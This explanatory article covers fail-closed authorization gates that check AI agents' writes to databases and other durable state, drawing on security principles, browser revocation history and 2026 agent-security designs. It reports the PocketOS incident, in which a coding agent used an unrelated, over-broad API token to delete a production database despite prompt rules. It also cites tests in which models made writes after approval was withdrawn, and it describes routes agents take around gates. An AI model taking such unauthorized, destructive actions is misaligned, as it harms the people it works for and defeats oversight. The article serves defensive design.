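# Fail-Closed Gates on AI Writes to Durable State

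## What is a gate on AI writes, and what does it mean for it to fail closed?

A gate on AI writes is a check between an AI agent and the data it can change. The agent proposes a change, and the gate lets it become permanent only if a valid record shows that someone authorized to approve it has done so. The gate fails closed if it also refuses changes when it cannot check whether permission exists, for instance because the service that grants permission is down. Most such designs for AI agents date from 2026, but they use ideas that computer security researchers developed in the 1970s. In a well-documented case from April 2026, an agent working without a gate deleted a company's database.

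### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and it kept its production database on the cloud platform Railway. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent (the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, written that weekend. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the block of persistent storage that holds a database. It searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave authority over the whole account. In nine seconds, a single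 API call deleted the production volume and, by Crane's account, its backups. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of bookings made in the previous three months.

Railway's account agrees with Crane's on the main facts but differs on two details. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. In Railway's post on the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but concedes that the setup process did not make it obvious which one to pick. Crane also believed that the backups were gone, whereas Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable in the interface. This second difference matters less now that Railway has recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent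 that deleted company's entire database* (2026), so Techzine's statement that recent data could not be fully recovered is out of date.

Until that week, a deletion through Railway's API took effect immediately, while a deletion through the web dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. This was documented behaviour. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a different volume a customer lost on 13 April, a Railway employee quoted the documentation's warning that an API deletion is permanent. Railway extended the 48-hour "soft delete" to the API, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May.

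There was no gate in this incident. Railway's API confirmed that the token was genuine and ran the command, but no component checked whether anyone had approved the deletion of that volume. No service was down, so the case is not evidence on whether gates should fail open or closed. A token restricted to domain settings would have prevented the damage. The soft delete is not a gate either, because it lets the deletion through unchecked and gives people two days to notice.

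### The parts of a gated write

An *agent* here is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools, including tools that change data. *Durable state* is data that outlives the agent's session, such as database rows, files, repositories, deployments, and the agent's own stored memory. A *write* is any operation that changes durable state, including deletion. The *sink* is the component that makes a write permanent, such as a database or a Git server, and the *commit* is the moment it does so. The *gate* is the check that every write must pass at the sink or just before it.

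The *governance layer* sits behind the gate and consists of the services that decide, record and withdraw permission, including policy, approval and audit services. One of these services, the *issuer*, grants permission and signs an *authorization token*, a verifiable record that a particular write is permitted. The authorization token covers only that write and must identify it exactly, whereas an API token, like the one in the PocketOS case, is a credential that gives access to whatever its account can reach.

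*ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) traces a single write of 128 bytes of test data, bound for Microsoft's Azure Blob storage, through a prototype. Before asking for permission, a trusted program called the adapter fixes the details of the write. It records the operation, the destination container, the object's name, the length of the data and a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the data changes. The issuer compares this request with its policy (in the experiment, a fixed test policy on who may write where and how much) and returns a signed token valid for that one write.

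The adapter then builds the outgoing request and recomputes the hash from the final data instead of copying it from the token. The gate checks the issuer's signature and the token's time limit, and confirms that the token matches the request and is unused. It marks the token as used and stores a receipt in a single local database transaction, then releases the request. A separate service with its own Azure credential uploads the data, then reads the object back and checks it against the approved hash. The commit happens when Azure stores the object. A crash between storing the receipt and uploading the data would leave a used token and no object.

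Wang acknowledges a weakness in the layout, which is that the gate runs inside the trusted client program and not in the storage service. The upload service checks that the receipt matches the request, but it cannot check that the gate wrote the receipt, so anyone with the service's credential could forge one. The prototype therefore protects against requests that are changed after approval or submitted twice, but not against an agent that gets hold of the credential. The PocketOS agent reached the production volume by getting hold of a credential.

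### Why the gate sits at the sink

The easiest place to put a rule is the prompt, the instructions that the model receives. PocketOS had rules there. When Crane later asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted a rule against running destructive Git commands unless the user requested them. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but Crane confirms that instructions of this kind were in place. They did not stop the deletion, and he concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing."

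One incident is little evidence of how often prompts fail. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) measured this under controlled conditions. The prompt told each model to make a change only while the owner's approval, and the conditions under which it was given, still held. In 36 runs per model, the owner withdrew the approval or altered a condition partway through, and the agent received no notice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of the 36 tasks with an unauthorized write, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30, and Google's Gemma 4 31B completed 34. The agents could have discovered 14 of the 36 changes by reading the data again, but none of their tools would have revealed the other 22. A model that followed its prompt exactly would still have made some of those writes, because the rule depended on facts it did not have. A check at the sink can use the current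 facts when the write is committed, and on the protected version of the same tasks no unauthorized write went through. Santos-Grueiro notes that this result holds by construction, since the sink and the scoring applied the same rule.

Another candidate is the agent's own software, which passes the model's tool calls to the outside world. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor on the host machine, points out that a check in that software can inspect only the actions the agent declares. The PocketOS agent sent a raw web request from the command line instead of using a labelled "delete database" tool, so a check built into a database tool would have missed it. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) addresses the more general problem that an agent can often reach the same data by several routes. Its commit step determines again what the action is and which route it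 takes, rather than relying on an earlier reading or the caller's assurance that nothing has changed.

Placing the check late is not enough if the agent can bypass it. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, observe that a signed certificate of approval enforces nothing unless the path to the infrastructure requires it, since an agent that keeps a standing credential can call the cloud provider directly. In their design, only a broker can obtain production credentials, and it creates a short-lived one for each approved change. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a gateway on a separate machine, ranks the remedies from weakest to strongest: scanning the agent's configuration for tools that bypass the gateway, locking down the network so that the gateway is the only way out, and keeping every secret on the gateway so that a tool that bypasses it has nothing to log in with. The guarantee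 in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) also depends on keeping the gate's own keys and counters out of the agent's reach. On a machine where the agent runs code, that means isolating the gate, for example in a sandbox.

Santos-Grueiro treats the agent, its prompt, the web pages it reads and the replies from its tools as untrusted, and trusts the sink, the gate, its policy and the issuers. The commit is the last point at which a system can withhold a write, so a check there applies even if something went wrong earlier, such as a misread instruction or a malicious web page.

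### Failing closed, failing open and "fail-safe"

An electric door lock is designed either to release or to stay locked when the power goes out. If an electromagnet holds the door shut, a power cut releases it, and the lock fails open. If a spring holds the bolt in place and the lock needs current to draw it back, the door stays shut, and the lock fails closed.

"Fail-safe" can mean either failing open or failing closed, depending on what needs protecting. A door in a burning office should be unlocked to protect the people inside, while a bank vault should be locked to protect its contents. Some engineers use "fail-safe" only for the first case and call the second "fail-secure".

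For a gate, the equivalent of the power cut is *no verdict*: the governance layer returns neither yes nor no, because a request timed out, a service crashed or the reply is unreadable. All gates let a write through on a yes and refuse it on a no. A gate that fails open lets the write through on no verdict as well, and a gate that fails closed refuses it. He and Yu's broker, for example, blocks a change when it cannot reach the service that lists withdrawn approvals, and it signs a record of having done so. (They also describe a bad signature as a case of failing closed, though strictly speaking that is a no.)

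One machine may need to block some actions and allow others when its gate fails. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a gate for robots controlled by a language model. If the policy checker throws an error or the gate's information is stale, the robot does not continue its mission. A separate policy can approve a short list of emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force or asking a person for help, because refusing those during an outage would make the robot more dangerous. Databases have fewer cases like this, but a write that shuts down a runaway process may be one.

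### The older principles

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder used "fail-safe" in the locked-vault sense in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which set out eight design principles. One of them, *fail-safe defaults*, is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. A system built this way refuses every request unless it has a reason to allow it. A list of forbidden commands instead allows anything its author did not think of. The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted was of this second kind. It prohibited destructive Git commands, so it did not cover deleting a storage volume through a web API. A permission-based rule needs no special treatment for outages, because an issuer that nobody can reach has not given permission.

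*Complete mediation*, from the same paper, requires checking authority on every access to every object. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) applies this principle to AI agents and stresses checking every attempt, not only the first. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned, as Wang notes, that a system that stores earlier decisions needs a reliable way to detect changes. An agent that obtains approval, works for an hour and then writes is relying on a stored decision.

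The component that does the checking is called a *reference monitor*, a term from the same period that is usually traced to Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor has to run on every access, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to examine and test thoroughly. The first requirement is why stray credentials matter so much, and the second is why the gate's keys must stay out of the agent's reach. Separating the gate from the governance layer helps with the third, because the gate only has to verify a token while the governance layer makes the harder judgement of whether a write is wise. Modern proofs rely on the same requirements. Santos-Grueiro checked his design with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and the result assumes that no write bypasses the sink. Without that assumption, his model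 contains an unauthorized commit.

### Safety without liveness

Computer scientists distinguish *safety* properties, which require that something bad never happens, from *liveness* properties, which require that something good eventually happens. For a gate, safety means that no unauthorized write ever commits, and liveness means that every authorized write eventually commits. A single unauthorized commit permanently violates safety, but no finite delay proves that liveness has been violated, because the write could still commit later.

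A fail-closed gate promises only safety. Wang states his guarantee as an implication that runs one way. In simplified notation, for a token *P*, an action *a* and a moment *t*:

Admit(*P*, *a*, *t*) ⇒ Decision(*a*, *t*) = execute

If the gate admits an action, a full policy review at that moment would have allowed it too. This depends on several assumptions, including that the issuer signs only what the policy allows, the adapter reports the action faithfully, and the gate's information is up to date. The gate may still refuse an action that a full review would allow, because the action's token has expired or never arrived, or because the gate's own database has failed. Santos-Grueiro likewise does not guarantee that a legitimate write will complete, and lists issuer outages among the things that can abort one.

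A gate that refused every write would keep the safety promise perfectly but would be useless, and designers differ on how much legitimate work they will give up. *Kairos* argues that a monitor that can only allow or refuse a write must err by either refusing legitimate work or letting attacks through, because it can only estimate where an agent's data came from and cannot specify the user's intentions in advance. It proposes holding a doubtful write in a staging area and deciding later. This saves some work that an immediate refusal would have discarded, but it requires storage for the pending change, and the monitor has to tell the agent if the write is eventually refused so that the agent does not continue as if it had succeeded.

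## Why should an outage block writes instead of letting them through?

Several 2026 designs for AI agents require writes to be blocked during an outage. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) specifies a check that can allow, deny or escalate an agent's tool call, and must deny it whenever the policy is unavailable. *Faramesh* (2026), a similar design, denies by default after a crash, a timeout or a break in the network. Operators can configure it to defer an action instead of denying it when the network breaks, but not to treat a missing response as permission.

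These design requirements do not show that blocking is the better choice. Browser makers faced a similar decision about security certificates and chose to fail open. The right choice depends on how much harm a bad write or a delay would do, and on how many of the writes during an outage are bad.

### The arguments for blocking

Blocking a write usually only delays it, while letting a wrong write through can do permanent damage. The agent can resubmit a blocked write once the governance layer recovers, and the gate can then make the decision it would have made earlier. If the gate lets a wrong deletion through, there may be nothing left to restore. But a bid in an auction that closes at noon is worthless at one o'clock, and a wrong edit to a file under version control takes a minute to undo. Blocking can also do damage if it interrupts a task halfway, for example after money has left one account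 and before it reaches another. The argument for blocking is strong for permanent deletions and gets weaker as writes become more urgent or easier to reverse.

If a check fails open, anyone who can cause an outage can also disable the check. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives an example from network hardware. A network switch uses a table of addresses to send each message only to the intended machine. An attacker can flood the switch with false addresses until the table overflows, and some switches then broadcast all traffic, which lets the attacker read it. A gate on AI writes could have the same weakness. Instructions on a malicious web page might lead an agent to flood the issuer with requests until it stops responding, and then submit the write the attacker wants.

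When the gate fails closed, that flood stops everyone's writes, so the attacker causes a delay instead of an unauthorized change. For most data, a delay is a much smaller loss, but an attacker who only wants to disrupt the business would prefer a gate that fails closed.

Bad writes may also be more common during an outage. The fault that takes down the issuer may also leave the agent reading old or incomplete data, and an agent that runs into unexpected errors may try to repair them, as the PocketOS agent did. Notice of a withdrawn approval may also fail to reach the gate. Santos-Grueiro's tests suggest that the agent will not stop the write itself in that case, since the models usually went ahead when they had not been told of a withdrawal. One incident and one laboratory test do not show how much the share of bad writes rises in a real outage. Delay can also be more harmful during an outage,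 because some of the blocked writes will be the repairs that would end it.

Finally, an agent can make many writes before anyone notices that the check has stopped running. An agent that makes one write per second makes 1,200 in a 20-minute outage. If each write independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing the check, there is about a 70% chance that at least one bad write gets through. But a gate that fails closed delays all 1,200 writes, so the agent's speed alone does not settle the question. It matters more that people notice when a gate fails closed, because work stops and somebody investigates. When it fails open, everything seems to be working, and administrators keep relying on a check that is not running. MITRE warns about this false sense of security. Meanwhile, the agent may build later writes on earlier mistakes, which makes the damage harder to undo.

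### When is blocking cheaper?

A simple calculation combines these arguments. Let *p* be the share of writes during the outage that a working gate would have refused. Let *L* be the average loss from letting one of those writes through, and *D* the average loss from delaying a legitimate write until the outage ends.

If the gate fails open, each write costs *pL* on average. If it fails closed, each write costs (1 − *p*)*D*, because delaying a write that should never have happened costs nothing. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

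*pL* > (1 − *p*)*D*

Adding *pD* to both sides and dividing by *L* + *D* gives the threshold:

*p* > *D* / (*L* + *D*)

Suppose an agent is changing a production database, where a delay costs $5 and a bad write costs $50,000. The threshold is 5 / 50,005, so the gate should block all writes if more than about 1 in 10,000 is bad. If the agent is instead writing temporary test data, where a delay still costs $5 but a bad write costs only 50 cents, the threshold rises to 5 / 5.50, and blocking makes sense only if more than about 91% of writes are bad. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a single company-wide setting is likely to be wrong for some of the company's data.

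An attacker changes the answer by raising *p*. Suppose that on an ordinary day the gate on the production database refuses only 1 write in 100,000. That is below the threshold, and failing open would cost about 50 cents per write, compared with $5 for blocking. Then an attacker causes an outage, and 10 of the next 1,000 writes are theirs. This raises *p* to at least 1% and the cost of failing open to $500 per write. An operator who estimates *p* from ordinary days will therefore underestimate it during an attack. The attacker will probably also raise *L* by choosing the most damaging write available.

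*L* is lower when a write is easy to reverse. If the database keeps deleted data and restoring it costs $45 in staff time, the threshold for a $5 delay rises from 0.01% to 10%. Railway's soft delete lowers *L* in this way, but only if somebody notices the mistake within 48 hours.

The rule has limits. *D* usually grows with the length of the outage, and nobody knows at the start how long it will last. If delaying a write to the production database costs $500 instead of $5, the threshold moves from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. The rule also counts a loss of $50,000 as exactly ten thousand times worse than a loss of $5, so a company that a single bad write could bankrupt should block at a lower *p* than the formula gives. Gates also refuse some harmless writes by mistake, so *L* has to be an average that includes those writes.

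### How browsers handled failed checks

When a browser connects to a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that site, signed by a company or non-profit called a certificate authority. If someone steals the key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires, but the browser needs a way to find out. For years the main method was the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the browser sent the authority a query about the certificate and received a signed reply.

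When a certificate authority's server didn't reply, a browser could reject the certificate (*hard-fail*, or failing closed) or accept it (*soft-fail*, or failing open). Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, explained in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) why browsers chose soft-fail. Connections to the authorities' servers often failed for innocent reasons. Hotel wifi networks, for instance, often show a secure login page but block all other traffic until the guest signs in, so a hard-fail browser would have rejected the login page. If every browser had used hard-fail, an attacker could also have taken down large numbers of websites by overloading a single authority's OCSP servers.

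Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, handled about 340 billion OCSP requests a month at its peak in 2025. If even one request in a thousand had gone unanswered, 340 million checks would have failed each month.

Langley nevertheless thought that soft-fail checks were useless. To exploit a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept traffic between the victim and the website, for example by running a fake wifi access point. An attacker who can do that can usually block the OCSP query too. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), he compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because they worked nearly all the time but failed when someone needed them.

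The software company GRC disagreed. According to ImperialViolet (2014), it argued that a browser could download an authority's full list of revoked certificates on a safe network and use it later to recognize a revoked certificate on a hostile one. This works only if the browser fetched the list after the revocation and the list has not expired. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) explains that browsers seldom downloaded these lists because they were large and slow to load. A list can also remain valid for up to 10 days, according to Entrust's *short lived certificates finally approved* (2023), so an attacker could supply an old one.

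Hard-fail would not have stopped every attack either. OCSP replies stay valid for several days, so an attacker could save a favourable reply from before the revocation and send it along with the stolen certificate. Strict browsers would have accepted this outdated reply, because failing closed only protects against missing replies.

Langley did find a case where soft-fail checks help. When a computer checks the signature on a program that arrived by email, the attacker may have been able to send the email without controlling the victim's network. To get past the check, the attacker would also have to block the OCSP query, which is much harder. A check that fails open therefore has some value against attackers who cannot interfere with it, but an agent on the same network as the issuer may well be able to.

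Today browsers mostly avoid the problem by checking a list they have already downloaded. Chrome generally makes no live checks. According to The Chromium Projects, Google collects revocations from certificate authorities and sends a selection to each copy of the browser, mainly to block certificates quickly in an emergency. An attacker can still block these updates, but has to keep blocking them from the moment of revocation until the attack. With a live check, the attacker only had to block the query during the attack.

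Since version 137, desktop Firefox has stored a compressed list that covers all revoked certificates in the public certificate logs, and it updates the list every 12 hours. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) puts the download at about 300 kilobytes a day and reports that Chrome's list covers only about 1% of revocations, or 35,000 out of four million. APNIC counted just 1,081 entries in Chrome's list, using a public tool that may not read the same list as the browser. By either count, Chrome's list omits most revocations. APNIC also lists Firefox as still making OCSP checks, but Mozilla, the better source on its own browser, announced that version 142 would stop them for domain-validated certificates, the most common kind.

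Certificate authorities are shutting down the live service. Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP servers on 6 August 2025. In *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, Aas (2025) gives privacy as the main reason, since every query revealed to the authority which website a person was visiting. Google's certificate authority set 1 May 2026 as the date for removing OCSP support (Google Trust Services, *October 2025*, 2025).

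Authorities are also making certificates expire sooner, which reduces the need to revoke them. Let's Encrypt is cutting the lifetime of its certificates from 90 days to 45. Langley had proposed certificates that last only a few days, so that an authority could in effect revoke one by declining to renew it. In a passage that APNIC quotes, he pointed out that nobody would notice if the authority went down for six hours, and that only an outage lasting days would cause trouble. This design fails closed after a grace period, but a stolen key keeps working until the certificate expires. APNIC calls revocation "same-week service in a nanosecond world", and for an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds, even a one-day grace period would be long.

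The decision rule helps explain why both sides of the browser argument were partly right. Very few failed checks involved a revoked certificate, so across all connections soft-fail probably did much less harm than blocking. But for the few people under attack, the attacker caused nearly every failed check, and soft-fail gave no protection. The browser could not distinguish these situations because an unanswered query looks the same in both.

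A company that gates its own agents runs both the issuer and the gate, so it can pay for spare capacity, and when the issuer fails, only its own agents have to wait. Hard-fail in browsers would have made millions of unrelated websites depend on a few outside organizations. A bad write to a production database can also do far more damage than a typical web visit to an impostor site. The browsers' decision is therefore weak evidence that failing closed is impractical for agents. Langley's criticism applies to agents more directly, because it depends only on whether the attacker can block the check.

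### When delay does the harm

The best case for failing open comes from systems where delay is dangerous. Suppose an agent that updates hospital records has just learned that a patient is allergic to penicillin. If an outage blocks the write, a doctor may prescribe the drug. If the write goes through and the agent is wrong, the doctor will probably choose a different antibiotic unnecessarily. If a delay costs $10,000 on average and a mistake costs $100, the gate should let the write through unless the probability that it is bad exceeds about 99%. When the agent is deleting an allergy warning, a mistake is worse than a delay, because a wrong deletion could kill someone, while a late one only leaves an unnecessary warning in place longer.

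Emergency work on computer systems raises a similar problem. Suppose an attacker steals an employee's password and also knocks out the approval service. A security agent tries to disable the account, but the gate blocks the change because nobody can confirm that the agent has permission. Failing closed helps the attacker, who can keep using the password while the defenders wait.

Approving emergency actions in advance, as *AuthGuard-R* does for robots, avoids part of this problem. The design lists the approved actions and sets narrow conditions on the robot's state for each one. If the authorization software crashes, the robot's controller must not carry out the language model's raw command for any other action. Strictly speaking, this design does not fail open even in an emergency, because someone has already given permission for the listed actions. A hospital could do the same for new allergy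 warnings, and a security team for disabling accounts.

Approval in advance works only for emergencies that somebody foresaw. An attacker may also try to exploit it, for instance by triggering an emergency rule that disables accounts to lock out the staff. For unforeseen emergencies, the designer still has to decide whether a late response or an unauthorized one is likely to do more harm, and in some systems the late response will do more.

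Failing open also makes sense when the check protects very little. A quota service may count the files each agent creates so that the company can control its storage bill. If the service goes down for ten minutes and the agents create a few hundred extra files, the company loses pennies, but stopping every agent could lose hours of work. A gate that fails closed on such a check makes a minor service a single point of failure for everything behind it. Google Cloud's 2025 outage showed how far that kind of failure can spread.

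Employees who lose a day's work to a broken approval service may also be tempted to give the agent a permanent password that bypasses the gate. That would be worse for the company than letting the gate fail open for an hour, because the agent could keep making unchecked writes after the outage ended. This risk is a reason to keep outages rare and short, and to let low-risk writes through. It is a weak reason to fail open on production data, where the same staff would have more to lose.

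### Published guidance on failing securely

General security guidance treats failing open as a danger, but it does not always recommend failing closed. MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration, takes the strictest view. Its entry CWE-636, "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')", covers products designed to fall back after an error to a less secure state than others available, such as one with the most permissive access rules. MITRE traces the weakness to a wish to "fail functional", meaning to keep a product running to save on administration and support. It suggests dividing a system into parts so that one failure does not affect the whole product. The entry is not binding, and it gives no method for weighing security against the harm from delay.

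The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leaves that judgement to each organization. Its catalogue of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), includes SC-24, "Fail in Known State". Under SC-24, the organization specifies which failures of which components the control covers, what state the system should enter, and what information it must preserve. In its explanation, NIST mentions loss of availability alongside loss of confidentiality and integrity, as well as injury to people and damage to property. A bank could satisfy SC-24 with a gate that refuses all writes during an outage, and a hospital could satisfy it with one that still accepts new allergy warnings, provided that the hospital chose this behaviour beforehand.

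The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a widely used list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. MITRE lists CWE-636 under the 2025 edition's category A10, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions". *OWASP Top 10 2025*, a guide to the release candidate by the software vendor Authgear, describes the category as new and says it groups 24 weaknesses related to poor error handling, including failing open.

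OWASP's category also covers errors that happen partway through a task. Secure Code Warrior's *new risk category on the owasp top ten*, another vendor's guide, gives the example of a financial transaction with several steps. If an error occurs partway through and the system does not undo the earlier steps, an attacker may be able to drain the account. Failing closed here means rolling back the whole transaction and starting again. This answers part of the objection that blocking can leave a task half finished, but only for steps that the sink can undo together, such as uncommitted changes to a database. It does not help with an email that the agent has already sent.

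### Cases in AI agent software

Flaws of this kind have already been found in AI agent software. GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, a page in a public vulnerability database, links 129 vulnerabilities to CWE-636. One entry, from June 2026, concerns OpenClaw, a program for running an AI agent and instructing it through chat services. Its code for handling messages from the chat service Mattermost "could fall open" when a message did not state its channel type. GitHub's advisory database withdrew this entry in August as a duplicate of another advisory. CVELogic's *CWE-636* lists an OpenClaw vulnerability under the same weakness, CVE-2026-53852, which let a user or program bypass limits on scope in versions before 2026.4.25.

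These entries record exploitable flaws, not damage done by an agent during an outage. The Mattermost flaw did not require an outage, because a single missing field could leave the check without the information it needed. An operator who tested the software only by shutting down the services it depends on could have missed the flaw.

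## What must an authorization token prove?

An authorization token must prove that someone with the right authority permitted the particular write, and that the permission still holds when the write commits. If the permission is too broad, a gate can check every write and still let a harmful one through. In the PocketOS case, the API token was genuine, but it did not show that anyone had approved the deletion.

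### Permission for a tool and permission for a request

Access rules for agents often apply to whole tools, so a rule that allows an agent to edit tickets lets it close one ticket or all of them. *Before the Tool Call* instead applies its policy to each call's tool name, parameters and context.

An approval can seem specific yet omit an important detail, such as which machine it covers. OpenClaw, the agent program with the Mattermost flaw, can run commands on several machines (nodes). When an operator approved a command for one node, the approval did not have to record which node it was for, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026). Someone could reuse the approval on another node in the same group. A command that deletes old files may be harmless on a test machine but disastrous on a production server. OpenClaw's developers fixed this flaw by storing the node with the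 approval and blocking the command on any other node.

Agent frameworks differ in how closely they tie an approval to a request. In October 2026, Santos-Grueiro found that the approval feature in LangChain, a popular agent framework, matched approvals to waiting tool calls by their position in a list. The software development kit (SDK) for the coding agent OpenHands ran every waiting action once the user confirmed. OpenAI's Agents SDK was stricter and tied each decision to an identifier for the call and a fingerprint of its arguments.

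### Hashing the request

To tie a token to one request, the issuer and the gate need a reliable way to tell whether two requests are identical. Several designs use a hash for this, as Wang's prototype does. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) gives a compact formula:

*h* = *H*(Encode(*domain*, *tool*, *operation*, *resource*, *arguments*))

*Encode* writes the request in a standard form, and *H* is a collision-resistant hash function, so nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. The paper separates the hashes of requests, contexts and policies, so that a hash made for one purpose cannot be used for another.

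The standard form is necessary because a hash depends on a request's exact characters, not its meaning. Software often represents a request as named fields whose order does not matter. "Ticket: 42, status: closed" and "status: closed, ticket: 42" are the same request but have different hashes, so a gate that hashed them as written would refuse a legitimate write. A standard form fixes the order of the fields, the spacing and similar details.

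*Encode* must also produce different outputs for different requests. If it joined the values without separators, a payment of $12 to account 345 and a payment of $123 to account 45 would both become "12345". A token for the first payment would then be valid for the second.

The gate compares the hash in the signed token with a hash of the final request. If the agent has replaced ticket 42 with ticket 99, added a recipient or altered one character of the payload, the hashes differ and the gate rejects the request. In *AGATE* (2026), a defence against attacks that combine several agent actions, a changed recipient or argument creates a new approval request. An earlier design by Santos-Grueiro, *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), puts each action into a standard manifest before authorizing it, and the agent cannot use the resulting permission for any other action.

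Every component must use the same standard form, or the match can be misleading. GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes how OpenClaw trimmed spaces from the ends of each part of a command before showing it to the user and recording the approval, but then ran the original, untrimmed command. Because a program's name can end in a space, OpenClaw could run a different program from the one the user approved.

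A token can prove that someone approved a request without proving that they understood it. People cannot read a hash, so they have to approve a description of the request instead. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends showing the tool, file and recipient that the monitoring software recorded, because the agent's summary may leave something out. It also recommends repeating the user's original restriction word for word, and checking again if the arguments change after the review.

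### The five kinds of evidence

An exact match is not enough if the owner has withdrawn the approval, or if the approval depended on something that has since changed. Santos-Grueiro covers both possibilities with *commit-time authorization* (CTA). Under this rule, a write may commit only if at least one complete and current justification authorizes that exact write at that moment. A justification can contain five kinds of evidence:

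| Evidence | What it proves | Who vouches for it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Permission covers this exact write and is still in force | The user or a policy service | Approval 3 allows a change to the status of ticket 42 |
| Premise | A fact that the permission depends on is still true | The service that holds the data | Ticket 42 is still at version 7 |
| Dependency | The earlier steps that the write relies on have finished | The approval service or the program coordinating the agents | The approval is final |
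| Binding | The request at the sink is the write that the grant covers | The software running the agent, the data service or the coordinating program | The target, operation and payload hash all match |
| Eligibility | The route the write took is still open | The approval service or the coordinating program | Nobody has cancelled the branch of work that produced the write |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. The other three are optional, because some writes do not depend on outside facts, earlier steps or a particular route.

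Different services have to attest to different evidence because no single service has all the information. A ticket service records which version of a ticket is current, but it may have no record that a manager has changed her mind about closing it. The agent can carry reference numbers for the evidence, but it cannot create or alter the evidence.

The grant establishes which write the owner permitted, and the binding establishes that the request at the sink is that write. In one set of tests, Santos-Grueiro used grants that contained only an approval number, and the gates accepted grants issued for other writes. Adding the full description of the write to each signed grant took 30 lines of code, and the gates then refused all six misused grants.

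Facts stated in the request belong to the binding, and facts about the world outside the request are premises. If an agent asks to run a script, the request includes the script's file name, which belongs to the binding. The script's contents are a premise because they are in a file on disk, which someone can change without changing the request.

### The validity formula

Let *c* be the exact write, described by an identifier, a target, an operation and a hash of its payload. Let *x* be that write together with the true state of the system at the time of the check. A justification *J* consists of a grant *g*, premises *P*, dependencies *O*, a binding *b* and eligibility evidence *e*. In slightly simplified notation, *J* is valid when

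Valid(*x*, *J*) ≡ Shape(*J*) ∧ Trusted(*J*) ∧ Coherent(*J*) ∧ Live(*g*, *c*) ∧ Current(*P*) ∧ Ready(*O*) ∧ Bound(*b*, *c*) ∧ Eligible(*e*)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so all eight conditions must hold:

- **Shape:** *J* contains every kind of evidence that the policy requires, exactly once.
- **Trusted:** each piece of evidence is authentic and comes from an issuer that the policy trusts for that kind.
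- **Coherent:** every piece of evidence names *J* as the justification it belongs to.
- **Live:** the grant is still in force and names the whole of *c*.
- **Current:** the premises match the actual state of the system.
- **Ready:** the dependencies are complete.
- **Bound:** the request at the sink is *c*.
- **Eligible:** nobody has cancelled or replaced the route.

An agent may hold several justifications for the same write. If *S* is the set of them, the gate lets the write through when at least one is valid:

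CTA(*x*, *S*) ≡ ∃*J* ∈ *S* : Valid(*x*, *J*)

If two managers have each approved a change and one withdraws, the other's approval is still enough. In Santos-Grueiro's tests with LangChain, the gate correctly allowed such a write.

If an outage keeps a required piece of evidence from arriving, the justification fails the Shape condition, and the gate refuses the write unless another justification is valid.

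### Why one justification must satisfy every part

Coherent is the least obvious of the eight conditions, and Santos-Grueiro uses a ticket to explain why it is needed. An owner gives approval 3 for a change to ticket 42 at version 7. Someone then edits the ticket, which moves it to version 8. The owner gives approval 4 for the same change at version 8, but later revokes it. Nobody has revoked approval 3.

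Suppose the change is to close the ticket, and version 8 added a note from the customer saying the problem had come back. The owner gave approval 3 before the note existed. After the edit, the owner agreed to close the ticket anyway, then changed their mind. Nobody now approves of closing the ticket in its current state, so the gate should refuse.

| Justification | Grant | Premise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
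| Approval 3 | Live | Version 7, out of date | Refuse |
| Approval 4 | Revoked | Version 8, current | Refuse |
| Approval 3's grant with approval 4's premise | Live | Version 8, current | Refuse, because the evidence comes from two justifications |

A gate that checks each fact separately would get this wrong. It would find that approval 3 is live and that the premise issued with approval 4 matches the current version. It would then close the ticket by combining parts of two approvals into one that nobody gave. Both pieces of evidence are genuine and up to date, so checking signatures and dates more carefully would not prevent the error.

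CTA requires one justification in which every part holds (∃*J* ∀part). The faulty gate reverses the quantifiers and requires only that each part hold in some justification (∀part ∃*J*). The Coherent condition enforces CTA's requirement, because the grant names one justification and the premise names another.

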